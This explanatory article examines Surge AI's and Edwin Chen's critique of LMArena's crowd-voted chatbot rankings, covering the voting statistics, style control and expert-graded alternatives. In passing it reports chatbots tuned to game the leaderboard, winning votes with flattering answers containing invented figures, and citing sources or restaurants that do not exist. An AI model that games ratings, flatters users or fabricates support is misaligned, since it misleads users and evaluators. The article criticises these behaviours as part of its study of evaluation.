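# Edwin Chen's critique of LMArena and crowd-voted chatbot leaderboards

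## What did Edwin Chen and Surge AI say about LMArena?

LMArena is a public website that ranks AI chatbots by visitors' votes. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it became the best-known ranking of language models. In December 2025, Edwin Chen, chief executive of the data company Surge AI, criticized the site in interviews, and Surge's research team did the same in a post on the company's website. They argued that casual visitors vote for answers that look good over correct ones, and that companies competing for those votes end up with worse models.

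In 2025, people called the site Chatbot Arena, LMArena or LMSYS, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. LMSYS was the name of the research group behind the site. The project became a company in spring 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

### How votes become a ranking

In each comparison, called a battle, a visitor types a prompt and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The site reveals which models wrote them after the visitor votes for one. According to Zhang (2025), in *LMArena*, a vote that someone casts after seeing the names does not count. LMArena's staff explained in Arena's *Our response* that they choose the best models for battles more often so that visitors get better answers.

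Visitors write the prompts, so there is no answer key. LMArena asks them to "decide which answer best fits your needs". A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News quoted that line in a thread posted by jumploops, *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, and pointed out that a visitor's needs may have little to do with facts, such as being entertained or winning an argument.

To turn millions of battles into one list, LMArena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from the 1950s for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. Singh, Nan and colleagues, who are critics of how the site is run, count this method among its strengths. Each model gets a single number, its Arena score. If model A has score a and model B has score b, the chance that A wins a battle between them is

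P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A 400-point lead gives a model odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance. Conversely, if model A wins a share p of its battles against model B, A leads by 400 × log10(p/(1 − p)) points. A 60% win rate means odds of 1.5 to one, so the lead is 400 × log10(1.5), or about 70 points. LMArena's software calculates the scores that make the votes cast most probable. It can compare two models that have never faced each other by using the opponents they share.

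Small differences in win rate decide places near the top. LMArena's *Search Arena* (2025), the leaderboard for models with web search, listed 13 models on 3 December 2025. The first had 1210 points and the second 1201, with margins of error of 11 and 12, so LMArena gave each a possible rank of first or second. By the formula, a nine-point lead means winning 51% of battles, and the 17 points between fourth and eleventh place mean winning 52%. A stylistic habit that wins a model one more vote in forty could therefore move it from eleventh place to about fourth.

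The basic model uses only the winner of each battle, so a vote for the correct answer counts the same as a vote for the better-looking one. Chen and Surge criticize this equal weighting.

### What each side sells

Chen grew up in Crystal River, Florida, and studied mathematics, computer science and linguistics at MIT, leaving in the third year for a hedge fund. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture investor, Chen then spent a decade working on content moderation and recommendation algorithms at Twitter, Google and Facebook. Chen repeatedly struggled to get enough good human-labelled data there, and founded Surge in 2020 to supply it.

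Surge sells human judgment to AI labs. Its workers write example answers, compare pairs of model outputs, write scoring guides and test models before release. Contrary Research lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral among its past and present clients, and puts its 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion, of which Meta paid $150 million. Surge charges from 50% more than its competitors to ten times as much, and justifies its prices by the quality of its work. It screens workers with tests, hides quizzes in their tasks and, as of August 2026, advertised $75 to $150 an hour for specialists in fields such as law and medicine. Surge has also worked to standardize human evaluation of models, which Chen discussed in July 2025 on the No Priors episode *The Power of Quality Human Data*. It publishes its own leaderboards, including Antidote, which covers professional judgment.

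Chen sells a product that competes with LMArena's. If laboratories came to believe that volunteers' votes were worthless and experts' grades were sound, Surge would be the obvious company to hire. One commenter in the jumploops thread dismissed the post as the work of a company whose product is, more or less, expert advice.

LMArena has a financial interest on the other side. Since September 2025 it has sold a service called AI Evaluations, which gives laboratories and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that annualized revenue from the service reached $100 million in June 2026, more than three times the December figure. Customers pay for what they use, and LMArena's chief executive has acknowledged that the income is not recurring. The company's valuation has nonetheless risen quickly.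 It raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), reported that it raised a further $200 million in October at $3.1 billion.

The laboratories on LMArena's public list are thus among the customers for its private reports. In an interview for Latent Space's *LMArena's $1.7B Vision* (2026), LMArena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, described the public leaderboard as a kind of charity and said that nobody can pay to add or remove a model. When it announced the October round, the company presented itself as a neutral third party. Even if both claims are right, LMArena's revenue depends on laboratories believing that its visitors' votes carry information, a belief Surge disputes. The two companies sell rival kinds of human judgment to many of the same buyers, which is a reason to check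 what either says about the other but doesn't show who is right.

### The statements

Chen was criticizing the leaderboard before December. On 16 September 2025, Lukas Biewald released an interview with him, *The Startup Powering The Data Behind AGI* (2025), on the podcast Gradient Dissent. Weights & Biases, the software company that publishes the podcast, lists a segment of about three minutes titled "What's wrong with LMSYS and benchmark hacking". Chen had made a broader complaint about test scores by July, when he told the podcast 20VC (2025) that models trained heavily on machine-made data are good at benchmark-style problems and terrible in real use.

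The company's December 2025 post, "LMArena is a cancer on AI", is the harshest of the statements. Chen did not sign it; the blog index Plushcap lists the author as the "Surge AI Research Team". The team opens by asking whether anyone would trust a medical system that rated doctors by the votes of average internet users after two seconds of listening. They write that LMArena works the same way: "random Internet users spend two seconds skimming, then click their favorite." They conclude that a model can climb the leaderboard by giving much longer answers and adding bold headers, bullet points and emojis. As evidence, Surge AI cites its own check of 500 votes, a majority of which its staff disagreed with, and Llama 4 Maverick, a model that Meta had tuned for the leaderboard.

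The team attributes all this to how LMArena is set up. Anyone on the internet can vote, nobody is paid, and LMArena removes no one for repeatedly failing to spot a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. Surge's researchers know that LMArena adjusts its scores for length and formatting, a procedure called style control. They regard it as alchemy, an attempt to make rigorous evaluation out of garbage, and say "you can't patch a broken foundation". They end by quoting the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who had urged LMArena's staff to consider whether the site was still worth running.

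The post has circulated in more than one wording. In January 2026, Hacker News readers quoted sentences that differ slightly from the text now on Surge's site, and a heading, "The Brutal Choice", that the current text lacks. Plushcap's summary also describes a plea for AI company leaders to put substance before rank, and praise for some labs that had done so.

Chen's own fullest statement came on 7 December, in an interview with Lenny Rachitsky for Lenny's Podcast titled *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini*. Chen used LMArena as an example of a larger fear, that the industry is "teaching our models to chase dopamine instead of truth". Chen described the voters in nearly the same terms as the post, as people "skimming these responses for two seconds and picking whatever looks flashiest", and compared them to shoppers who buy tabloids at the grocery store. Chen cited no timing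 data for the two seconds. Chen was more specific than Surge about how to raise a model's rank, saying that more bold text, twice the emojis and three times the length will do it even if the model starts getting answers wrong. Chen said Surge had seen this in data but did not describe the data.

On the podcast, Chen also explained why laboratories try to rank higher on LMArena. He said their sales teams meet corporate buyers who ask why they should pay for a model that is only fifth on the leaderboard. He also said researchers tell Surge that they will be promoted only if they raise the rank, though they expect that doing so will probably make the model worse. This testimony is second-hand, comes from unnamed people, and is the hardest part of his argument for outsiders to check, but Surge works with most of the leading laboratories and is well placed to hear it.

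In the interview on Lenny's Podcast, Chen said he did not trust fixed benchmarks either, because many contain wrong answers and because a test with one correct answer per question is easier to train for than messy real work. He criticized the pop-ups in which ChatGPT asks users to choose between two answers for the same reason as LMArena, saying that people click on whatever looks flashiest. He proposed instead that experts hold long conversations with a model in their own field, run the code it writes and check its equations, which is roughly the service Surge sells. Asked which laboratory was doing better than the rest, Chen named Anthropic, a Surge client since 2022.

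Eight days later, on 15 December, Chen took the criticism to another podcast, Unsupervised Learning.

### The argument in six premises

Together, the statements make one argument. Chen and Surge never set it out in numbered form, and they do not both assert every part of it.

1. Voters skim. They give a battle a few seconds and do not check facts. (Chen and Surge.)
2. They therefore reward presentation over correctness. Length, formatting, emojis and a confident tone win votes that accuracy should have won. (Chen and Surge.)
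3. Changing presentation is the cheapest way to climb, cheaper than making a model more capable. (Chen and Surge.)
4. Laboratories have commercial reasons to climb, because buyers ask about rank and managers reward it. (Chen, in detail; Surge says only that companies optimize for the leaderboard.)
5. Training for rank makes models worse. (Chen and Surge.)
6. Statistical correction cannot rescue bad votes. (Surge.)

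The first premise matters less than its prominence suggests. If careful readers would prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, but half of all voters do not read the responses and pick at random, A still wins 55% of battles, and its lead shrinks from 70 points to 35. A commenter in the jumploops thread made the same objection, saying that it should not matter whether users are experts so long as they are right more than half the time. Careless votes that cancel out make LMArena's ratings less precise, but collecting more votes can make up for that.

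Carelessness distorts the ranking only under the second premise, that hurried voters err in the same direction. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes in bold headers and bullet points. If one voter in five always picks the formatted answer and the others split evenly, the formatted model wins 60% of battles and leads by 70 points. That was roughly the gap between first and fifth place on the search leaderboard of December 2025. Collecting more votes would make the scores more precise but would not remove this bias.

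Premises four and five extend the argument from a misleading leaderboard to actual harm. If laboratories had no reason to climb the leaderboard, they could ignore it, and its errors would mislead only its readers. Chen's remark that a model can rise while hallucinating is not enough to support the fifth premise, because it shows at most that the votes don't penalize errors. Training for votes makes a model worse only if it reduces accuracy or some other quality that users need, and a laboratory could in principle add the bold text without changing anything else.

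The sixth premise is meant to answer the obvious objection that a known bias can be measured and subtracted. How strong the premise is depends on what went wrong with the votes. Software can count words, headers and emojis, so LMArena can estimate their effect on votes. But when a voter picks a false answer because it sounded confident, nothing in the record of that battle marks the answer as false.

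## Do casual voters pick wrong answers, and do paid experts judge better?

Surge AI's main evidence against LMArena's voters is its check of 500 votes, in which its staff disagreed with 52% of them. Surge published the figure under the heading "52% Wrong" and gave two battles as examples.

In one of Surge's two examples, the winning answer said Dorothy speaks a line in *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz. In the other, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Surge is right that this is false. The round pan has an area of π × 4.5², or about 64 square inches, and the rectangular pan has an area of 117, so at equal depth the rectangular pan holds nearly twice as much. Neither mistake takes an expert to catch. A commenter in the jumploops thread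 noted that you could check the first by watching the first half hour of the film and the second with some craft paper.

The 52% is harder to interpret because Surge does not say how its staff picked the 500 votes, who graded them, whether the graders knew which answer had won, or how they treated ties.

How ties are handled matters most. LMArena's voters can choose either answer, call a tie, or say that both are bad. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper from the group behind LMArena, defines agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question, and allows ties to be included or excluded. If Surge used only battles that had a winner and made its graders pick one too, voters flipping coins would disagree with the graders 50% of the time, however good the graders were. In a sample of 500, chance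 alone can move that figure by four points either way, so a 52% disagreement rate would be indistinguishable from coin-flipping.

Now suppose ties counted as a third verdict. In a large set of LMArena votes from 2025, 36% went to model A, 37% to model B and 27% were ties of some kind. Two people choosing verdicts at random in those proportions would disagree about 66% of the time, so 52% disagreement would mean that voters and graders agreed a good deal more than chance predicts. Surge didn't say whether ties counted, so its figure could mean either that the votes are worthless or that they carry real information.

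The figure also depends on how the staff chose the votes. In a random sample, many battles would be between answers of about equal merit, where people could disagree without anyone being wrong. If the staff looked for factual questions with suspicious winners, the figure would be poor evidence about the typical vote.

### When one answer is right and the other wrong

Mathematics allows a cleaner test because a grader's taste matters less. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models, which LMArena collected between April and July 2025 and later released. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to pick out the 2,773 mathematics prompts, from a total of 8,035, that had a definite, checkable answer. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then marked both responses to each prompt, and the researchers kept the 2,143 battles on which the two AI judges agreed. In 23% of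 these, or about 490 battles, one model was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right answer in 74% of those cases.

The 74% result is strong evidence against random voting, because voters who ignored the content would have scored 50% at most. Many voters could still have skimmed, since the result would also have been 74% if 52% of them had picked blindly and the rest had found the right answer. Jung and colleagues found the mistakes on problems with complex formulas or precise calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. Voters have to do the calculation themselves to judge those answers.

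Jung and colleagues do not say whether all the voters in the other 26% chose the wrong answer or whether some called a tie. My guess is that some called a tie, because the same analysis reports how often voters named a winner when both answers were right, which means the researchers had not removed ties from the data.

 If half of the 26% were ties, then voters who picked a side picked the right one 85% of the time.

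The 74% figure may be too low, because when both AI judges made the same marking error, a voter who chose the correct answer was counted as wrong. It may also be too high, because the researchers dropped 630 problems on which the judges disagreed. Those problems were probably harder than average, and voters may have done worse on them.

Both answers were right in 67% of the 2,143 battles, and voters still named a winner in 56% of those. That is about 800 votes between two correct answers, compared with about 365 for a correct answer over a wrong one, so correctness could not have decided most of the mathematics votes that moved a model's score. Voters may have gone by presentation or by the quality of the explanation, which is a reasonable thing to vote on. No single style dominated among the winners, since GPT-5.2 tagged 50% of them as concise and 48% as elaborate.

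Chen and Surge's second premise, that voters reward presentation over correctness, is therefore too strong for mathematics, where correct answers usually beat wrong ones. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that voters choose on something other than correctness when both models are right. Such battles will become more common as models improve.

Jung and colleagues also found more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there". Voters named a winner in 79% of those battles, compared with 72.5% for the whole set, though the replies were often similar in quality. The researchers regard these choices as arbitrary noise, but if voters consistently preferred more cheerful replies, that would be a bias. Either way, greetings make up less than 1% of the votes.

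Other prompts suggest that voters took more care. Visitors asked 205 times how many r's are in "strawberry", a well-known test question whose answer they presumably knew. One commenter in the jumploops thread described asking LMArena's models about niche subjects that the commenter knew perfectly, so that mistakes would be easy to spot. Another replied that there was no reason to think such a user was typical.

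### How often voters and experts agree

Most prompts have no answer key, so researchers have compared voters with experts instead. For *Chatbot Arena*, the site's founding paper, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) sampled 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. They gave the prompts and answers, without the models' names, to graduate students at Berkeley, who checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

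| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Voters and expert 1 | Voters and expert 2 | Expert 1 and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The last column is a practical ceiling, since voters are unlikely to agree with experts more than experts agree with each other. In the GPT-3.5-Turbo battles, the voters came close to it, and the second expert agreed with them more often than with the first expert. In the Llama battles, they fell about 14 points short. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. LMArena's founders had therefore acknowledged part of Chen's criticism almost two years before he made it.

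The agreement rates are less impressive than they look because GPT-4-Turbo was much better than its opponents. Voters preferred it in 76% to 81% of battles and experts in 83% to 89%. If both groups had picked GPT-4-Turbo at those rates without looking at the particular answers, and nobody had called a tie, they would still have agreed 67% to 75% of the time. Much of the agreement may just reflect that both groups could tell which model was better overall.

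Voters and experts still put the models in the same order, which is the main thing voters need to get right for a leaderboard, but the votes made the gap look smaller. The Arena score formula gives GPT-4-Turbo a lead over Llama-2-13B of about 250 points based on the votes, and 330 to 370 based on the experts' verdicts. A similar loss of precision would matter more between today's leading models, which are often only a few points apart.

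LMArena's researchers repeated the exercise in 2025 for models with web search. Three experts regraded 100 battles and, excluding ties, agreed with the voters 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random voting. With so few battles, the margin of error is at least nine points. The researchers also argued that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted from it, so a disagreement does not prove the voter wrong. The 68% agreement is far higher than the 48% implied by Surge's check. Either Surge counted ties differently, or it chose unusual battles, or its graders had different standards.

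### Do voters check citations?

The search battles also produced some of the best evidence for Chen and Surge. In a sample of about 800 conversations, LMArena's researchers used a language model to check whether each cited web page supported the claim attached to it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. They then estimated how each kind of citation correlated with votes. Supporting and irrelevant citations had nearly the same coefficients, 0.29 and 0.27, while citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

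These are correlations, so something else about the answers could be responsible. But we would expect this pattern if voters saw that an answer had sources and did not open them. Voters could often check a mathematics answer by working through the problem on the page, but they had to open the source to spot a false citation.

Judges with more expertise behave somewhat differently from LMArena's voters. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), Hou, Daumé and colleagues studied two sets of comparisons of answers to scientific questions, one with 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers and the other with 169 by PhD-level annotators. All the judges could open the sources. In both sets they tended to prefer answers with fewer citations, while LMArena's voters preferred more. The PhD-level annotators also penalized answers whose numbered citations did not match the reference list.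 A one-standard-deviation increase in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points.

This does not quite show that experts catch what casual voters miss, because a missing entry in a reference list is visible without opening any source. Hou and colleagues therefore measured a different kind of care from the one LMArena's researchers tested. Length also had an effect of 21 points per standard deviation in the smaller set, twice that of mismatches, but no reliable effect in the larger one. Hou and colleagues warn that even experts are "not immune from lazy or heuristic assessments" of citations.

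### Are voters getting more careful?

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied how LMArena's voters changed over time, using 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not been updated. (Zihan Chen, the first author, is not Edwin Chen.) For the same pair, the share of voters who said both answers were bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The share rose among returning voters as well as newcomers, so a change in who was voting cannot explain all of the rise.

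Voters rejected both answers more and more often, which people who click on whatever looks flashiest would have little reason to do. But Chen, Zheng and Zhu cannot tell whether voters read more closely or just expected more. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed at about two-thirds in 2024, which suggests that voters were not becoming less attentive. It is weaker evidence that they were right, because the researchers used the votes themselves to decide which model was stronger.

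LMArena has some quality control, contrary to Surge's claim, but it would not settle whether casual voters pick wrong answers. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues described a test that flags visitors whose votes differ from the usual pattern for the same models. In a trial with 25 suspicious users and 25 normal ones, the stricter setting flagged 14 people, 13 of them correctly, and missed the other 12 suspicious users. The test is designed to catch spam and manipulation. It would not flag voters who fall for the same confident falsehood as everyone else, because their votes fit the usual pattern.

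### Surge's alternative: Antidote

Surge AI launched Antidote in May 2026. Its graders include lawyers, doctors and senior engineers, who judge answers in their own fields and can spend hours on one response. They run code and check citations. The prompts come from their own past, such as a bug they were stuck on or a decision they had to make, so they often know how things turned out.

Surge asks its graders to put substance before presentation, use questions with real stakes, judge taste as well as correctness, and mark down flattery. The aim is to identify the answer a person would still be glad to have received a month later. Graders predict this from their expertise and their knowledge of how the original problem ended.

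Surge's examples show what graders can catch with the extra time. When asked about repairing dopamine receptors, one model linked to real pages on PubMed, a database of medical research, but graders who opened them found papers unrelated to the claims. LMArena's search voters seem to have missed this kind of error. In another case, someone who worked in Latham, New York, asked where to live, and a grader from the area found that most of the restaurants one model recommended did not exist. An LMArena visitor asking about their own town would have the same local knowledge, but the grader also had the time and a reason to check.

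Much less is public about Antidote than about LMArena. The leaderboard on Surge AI's *Benchmarks* page gives scores and 95% confidence intervals for 47 models, but not the prompts, answers or votes behind them. Surge's launch post omits the number of graders and how often they agreed. Jung and colleagues could measure the mistakes of LMArena's voters because LMArena releases some of its votes, but nobody outside Surge can do the same for Antidote's graders.

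Antidote's careful grading has not produced a clear winner either. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1099 points, but its confidence interval overlapped with those of the next six models. If Antidote's points work like LMArena's, Claude Fable 5 would beat the seventh-placed model in only about 53% of comparisons.

### Does paying people make them better judges?

Some commenters in the jumploops thread doubted that paying raters would solve the problem. One argued that paid workers maximize their pay, not the quality of their judgments. Another replied that any sensible employer would check the work, and a third answered that workers would then learn to satisfy the checks. A commenter who runs human evaluations for a living said that statistical models can estimate how reliable raters are even without an answer key, but added that "people are easily fooled, even PhD experts".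 If such models work, LMArena could also use them to give more weight to its better voters without paying anyone.

Scale AI, another company that sells human-labelled data, took the opposite approach to Surge when it launched its SEAL Showdown leaderboard in September 2025. A product manager told Bloomberg Law (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025) that voting was "voluntary and unpaid" and that contributors got free access to expensive models. Scale AI presented this as a strength, because votes would reflect "authentic user preferences, not forced feedback". But the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes strong preferences for length and formatting among those users too.

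Experts' judgments also depend on taste. Surge makes taste one of Antidote's criteria. Its example is prose with four metaphors in five sentences, which it says a high school student might admire but its own staff do not. Many readers would agree with Surge, but that is still a preference rather than a fact about the answer. *HUMAINE*, a leaderboard from the research-recruitment company Prolific, found that age divided raters more than any other demographic trait it recorded. A panel of established professionals may therefore rank models differently from the public even when both read carefully.

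Surge profits from demand for expert graders and has long found fault with other people's data. Surge AI's *Blog* lists audits from 2022 that reported errors in 36% of HellaSwag, a popular test for language models, and in 30% of a Google dataset on emotions. Those audits may well have been right, and they show that Surge has experience with this kind of work, but they also advertise its services. Antidote has a further conflict of interest because Surge ranks models made by its own customers, and some of those models may have been trained on judgments from the same kind of experts who now grade them.

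The obvious way to test Antidote is to compare its ranking with LMArena's for the same models and dates. Surge's launch post attacks LMArena at length but does not make that comparison. If the two rankings were nearly the same, voters' mistakes would mostly cancel out, and expert grading would add little to the overall order. If models with long, heavily formatted answers ranked much lower on Antidote, Surge would have much better evidence than its 500 votes.

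## How much does presentation sway the ranking, and can statistics correct it?

Suppose careful voters prefer model X to model Y 70% of the time, and half of all voters are careless. If the careless voters choose at random, X still wins 60% of battles. But if 80% of them pick Y for its bold headers and bullet points, X wins only 45% and falls 35 rating points behind Y.

The reversal depends on how many voters share the taste. If only one voter in five is careless and 80% of those pick Y, X still wins 60% of battles, the same rate as when half the voters flipped coins. Researchers can't tell from the win rate alone whether voters are sloppy or biased. They have to check whether the longer or more decorated answer wins more often than expected from the two models' records.

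### How style control works

LMArena's maintainers made that check in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) opens with the questions of why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people's experience with them suggested. The maintainers responded with style control, which works in four steps.

1. For each battle, count the tokens (words or pieces of words), headers, bold passages and lists in both answers.
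2. Turn each pair of counts into a relative difference, (A − B) / (A + B). Twenty extra tokens give 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. Rescale the results so that 1 means one standard deviation, roughly a typical gap between two answers.
3. Add the four differences to the Bradley–Terry model, each with its own coefficient:

 log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + c₁ × length + c₂ × headers + c₃ × bold + c₄ × lists

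4. Find the strengths and coefficients that together make the votes cast most probable, then rank the models by strength alone.

The resulting score estimates how a model would do if its answers were as long and as heavily formatted as its opponents'. The coefficients come from variation in a model's own answers. If a model beats the same opponents more often when its answers are longer, length gets a positive coefficient.

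LMSYS reported a coefficient of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of battles, an advantage of about 43 points. The same increase in lists is worth five points, in headers four and in bold text three. Long answers also tend to contain more formatting, so the statistical model has to divide the effect between length and formatting. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient rose to 0.111 for lists and 0.056 for bold text.

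The adjustment moved some models a long way:

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

People who doubted the ranking were partly right. Two small models ranked as high as they did in large part because of the length and formatting of their answers, and Claude ranked lower because it wrote plainly. But the leader stayed first under every adjustment LMSYS made to the scores.

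### Was presentation the cheapest way to climb?

Chen and Surge's third premise is that changing presentation is the easiest way to climb the leaderboard. LMSYS's figures make this believable for length. Forty-three points is more than twice the gap between fourth and eleventh place on the December 2025 search leaderboard. Making a model write more is surely easier than making it reason better, but nobody in the dispute has published figures on the effort either takes.

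*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control has been the default view of LMArena's leaderboard since May 2025. The default score had therefore been discounting length and bold text for seven months when Chen gave his recipe for climbing the leaderboard in December 2025, which is a problem for his premise. A laboratory could still gain if its longer answers won more votes than the average coefficient predicted, but style control had already removed most of the easy gains.

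The search leaderboard was an exception. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company returned it to unadjusted scores by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there and the company wanted to study the difference.

Emojis did little to win votes, by LMArena's own measurements. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 paper by LMArena contributor Connor Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and tone to the adjustment, using a Google model to label each chatbot's tone. The emoji coefficient was −0.0039, which is practically zero. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure doesn't account for which models wrote them. In the regression, which does, the coefficients for tone were all far smaller than the one for length.

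One of their results shows why a preference for style is not always a mistake. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which the researchers attribute to some people having asked the chatbot to insult them.

### The same question on a French site

The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA, which opened to the public in October 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 of its French-language votes, excluding ties. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA. The researchers rebuilt the text each voter saw when voting and measured vocabulary, readability and sentence length as well as formatting.

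In their full model, bold text raised the odds of winning by 11% per standard deviation, length by 8% and emojis by 3%. Odds 11% better than even mean winning 52.6% of battles, or about five extra wins in every 200. That sounds trivial, but it is worth 18 points, and leading models are often closer together than that. (LMSYS scaled its differences another way, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.)

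Varied vocabulary had a 17% effect, larger than that of any kind of decoration. Voters can see bold text at a glance but have to read to notice word choice, so this result fits poorly with the idea that everyone skims. It doesn't prove that voters read carefully, because an answer that uses the right technical terms will also score as varied.

Bold text raised the odds of winning by 16% when people voted after one exchange, but by only 3% when they voted after several. Nearly nine in ten votes came after a single exchange. Voters may rely less on appearance once they have seen a model handle a follow-up question. But voters chose whether to continue, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

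The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, while OpenAI's GPT-5.3, which has a plainer style, rose 43. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, the site's own style control lifted GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and dropped Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

### Bias or quality?

Most people who follow AI would find the adjusted French ranking more sensible, but Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the rankings with capability tests that do not use votes. Across 38 models, the unadjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks (1 would mean the same order). Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.70, and the full adjustment lowered it to 0.64. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on all seven tests. Each drop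 was small enough to be chance, and the 38 models did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so the comparison left out some of the largest changes in rank. Still, if style control mainly removed voters' mistakes, we would expect the correlations to rise.

Better models also tend to format more, so formatting may not be why heavily formatted models rank higher. If someone asks how to reset a router, numbered steps are easier to follow than a paragraph, so a voter has good reason to prefer them. But another model might set out the wrong procedure in equally neat steps. Style control counts lists without measuring whether they helped, so it subtracts the same amount from both answers. This removes quality in the first case and bias in the second, and vote data contain only the sum of the two.

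*RSI Arena* shows the same difficulty. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same starting model, then asked conference visitors and people online to vote on the chatbots' answers. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. They counted a vote only if the person had had time to read both answers, and voters passed 100 of 102 checks in which one answer was off-topic, so the voters were paying attention. NVIDIA's own version of the model led the best of the ten chatbots by 21 points before style control and by one point after it.

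The agents then received the votes on their models and three more days of training. One model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and it gained 172 points on NVIDIA's version even after the adjustment for length. Perhaps 61 tokens had been too few to answer people's questions properly, or the adjustment may have accounted for only part of the appeal of a long answer.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly showing voters the same content with or without formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials on length and formatting, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still asking for such an experiment in 2026. In the meantime, they recommend publishing both rankings side by side.

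Another approach is to change how people judge. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models handle social situations, recruited and trained judges who had to justify every choice in writing by pointing to something specific in the answers. The longer answer won only 51% of comparisons, so the length bias had almost disappeared. The written reasons can't fully explain this result, because the replies were only one to three sentences long and had no rich formatting. The winner was longer by just 14 tokens on average.

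### What style control leaves in the score

The adjustment removes only the effects of what it measures. A model's score therefore still reflects correctness, which voters often reward; they chose the correct answer in 74% of the mathematics battles where only one answer was right. The score also reflects confidence, flattery and convincing falsehoods.

In an example Surge AI gives from LMArena's data, a user asked how to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. The winning answer called this "a thrilling challenge" and laid out a plan with tables and invented figures for real companies. The losing answer explained that a ten-million-fold return was impossible. Style control would adjust for the winner's headers and length, but not for the votes it won by telling the user what they wanted to hear.

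In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested this kind of error more directly by deliberately writing flaws into answers. Their judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Adjusting for the number of headers or bold passages would not correct for that.

If a language model can label tone, it can probably label flattery and confidence too, and LMArena could add both to the regression. Factual errors are harder to measure because someone or something has to check each answer. If an AI model did the checking, the leaderboard would depend on that model's judgment as well as the voters'.

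The sixth premise, that statistics cannot rescue bad votes, is therefore right about some faults and wrong about others. In May 2026, LMArena added terms to its regression to correct two biases it had found after it began turning a tenth of ordinary chats into battles. Voters in these battles favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model they had just been using. Subtracting the effect of screen position loses nothing of value, because position has nothing to do with an answer's quality. LMArena can also subtract the effect of length, but it cannot know how much quality it removes in the process, and it has no comparable effect to subtract when an answer is confidently false.

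### How LMArena defends the votes

LMArena does not seem to have replied directly to Surge's post, though its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed an academic paper about private testing. Readers have to infer LMArena's argument about presentation from its methods and earlier statements.

The maintainers mainly argue that votes measure what people prefer, and that presentation is part of that preference. As LMSYS put it in 2024, "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". On this view, style control splits one preference into two parts so that readers can see both, rather than repairing a faulty measurement. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to know which chatbot people will like, but a weaker one to the corporate buyers Chen described, who take a high rank to mean a more capable model.

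LMArena was open about the problem more than a year before Surge's post. In an interview for Latent Space's *In the Arena*, Anastasios Angelopoulos and his colleague Wei-Lin Chiang spent about twelve of the 41 minutes on biases in human preference, style control and the site's categories. Surge treats such candor as an admission that the data are bad, but outsiders can at least study a known bias, and LMSYS released its votes and code so that they could.

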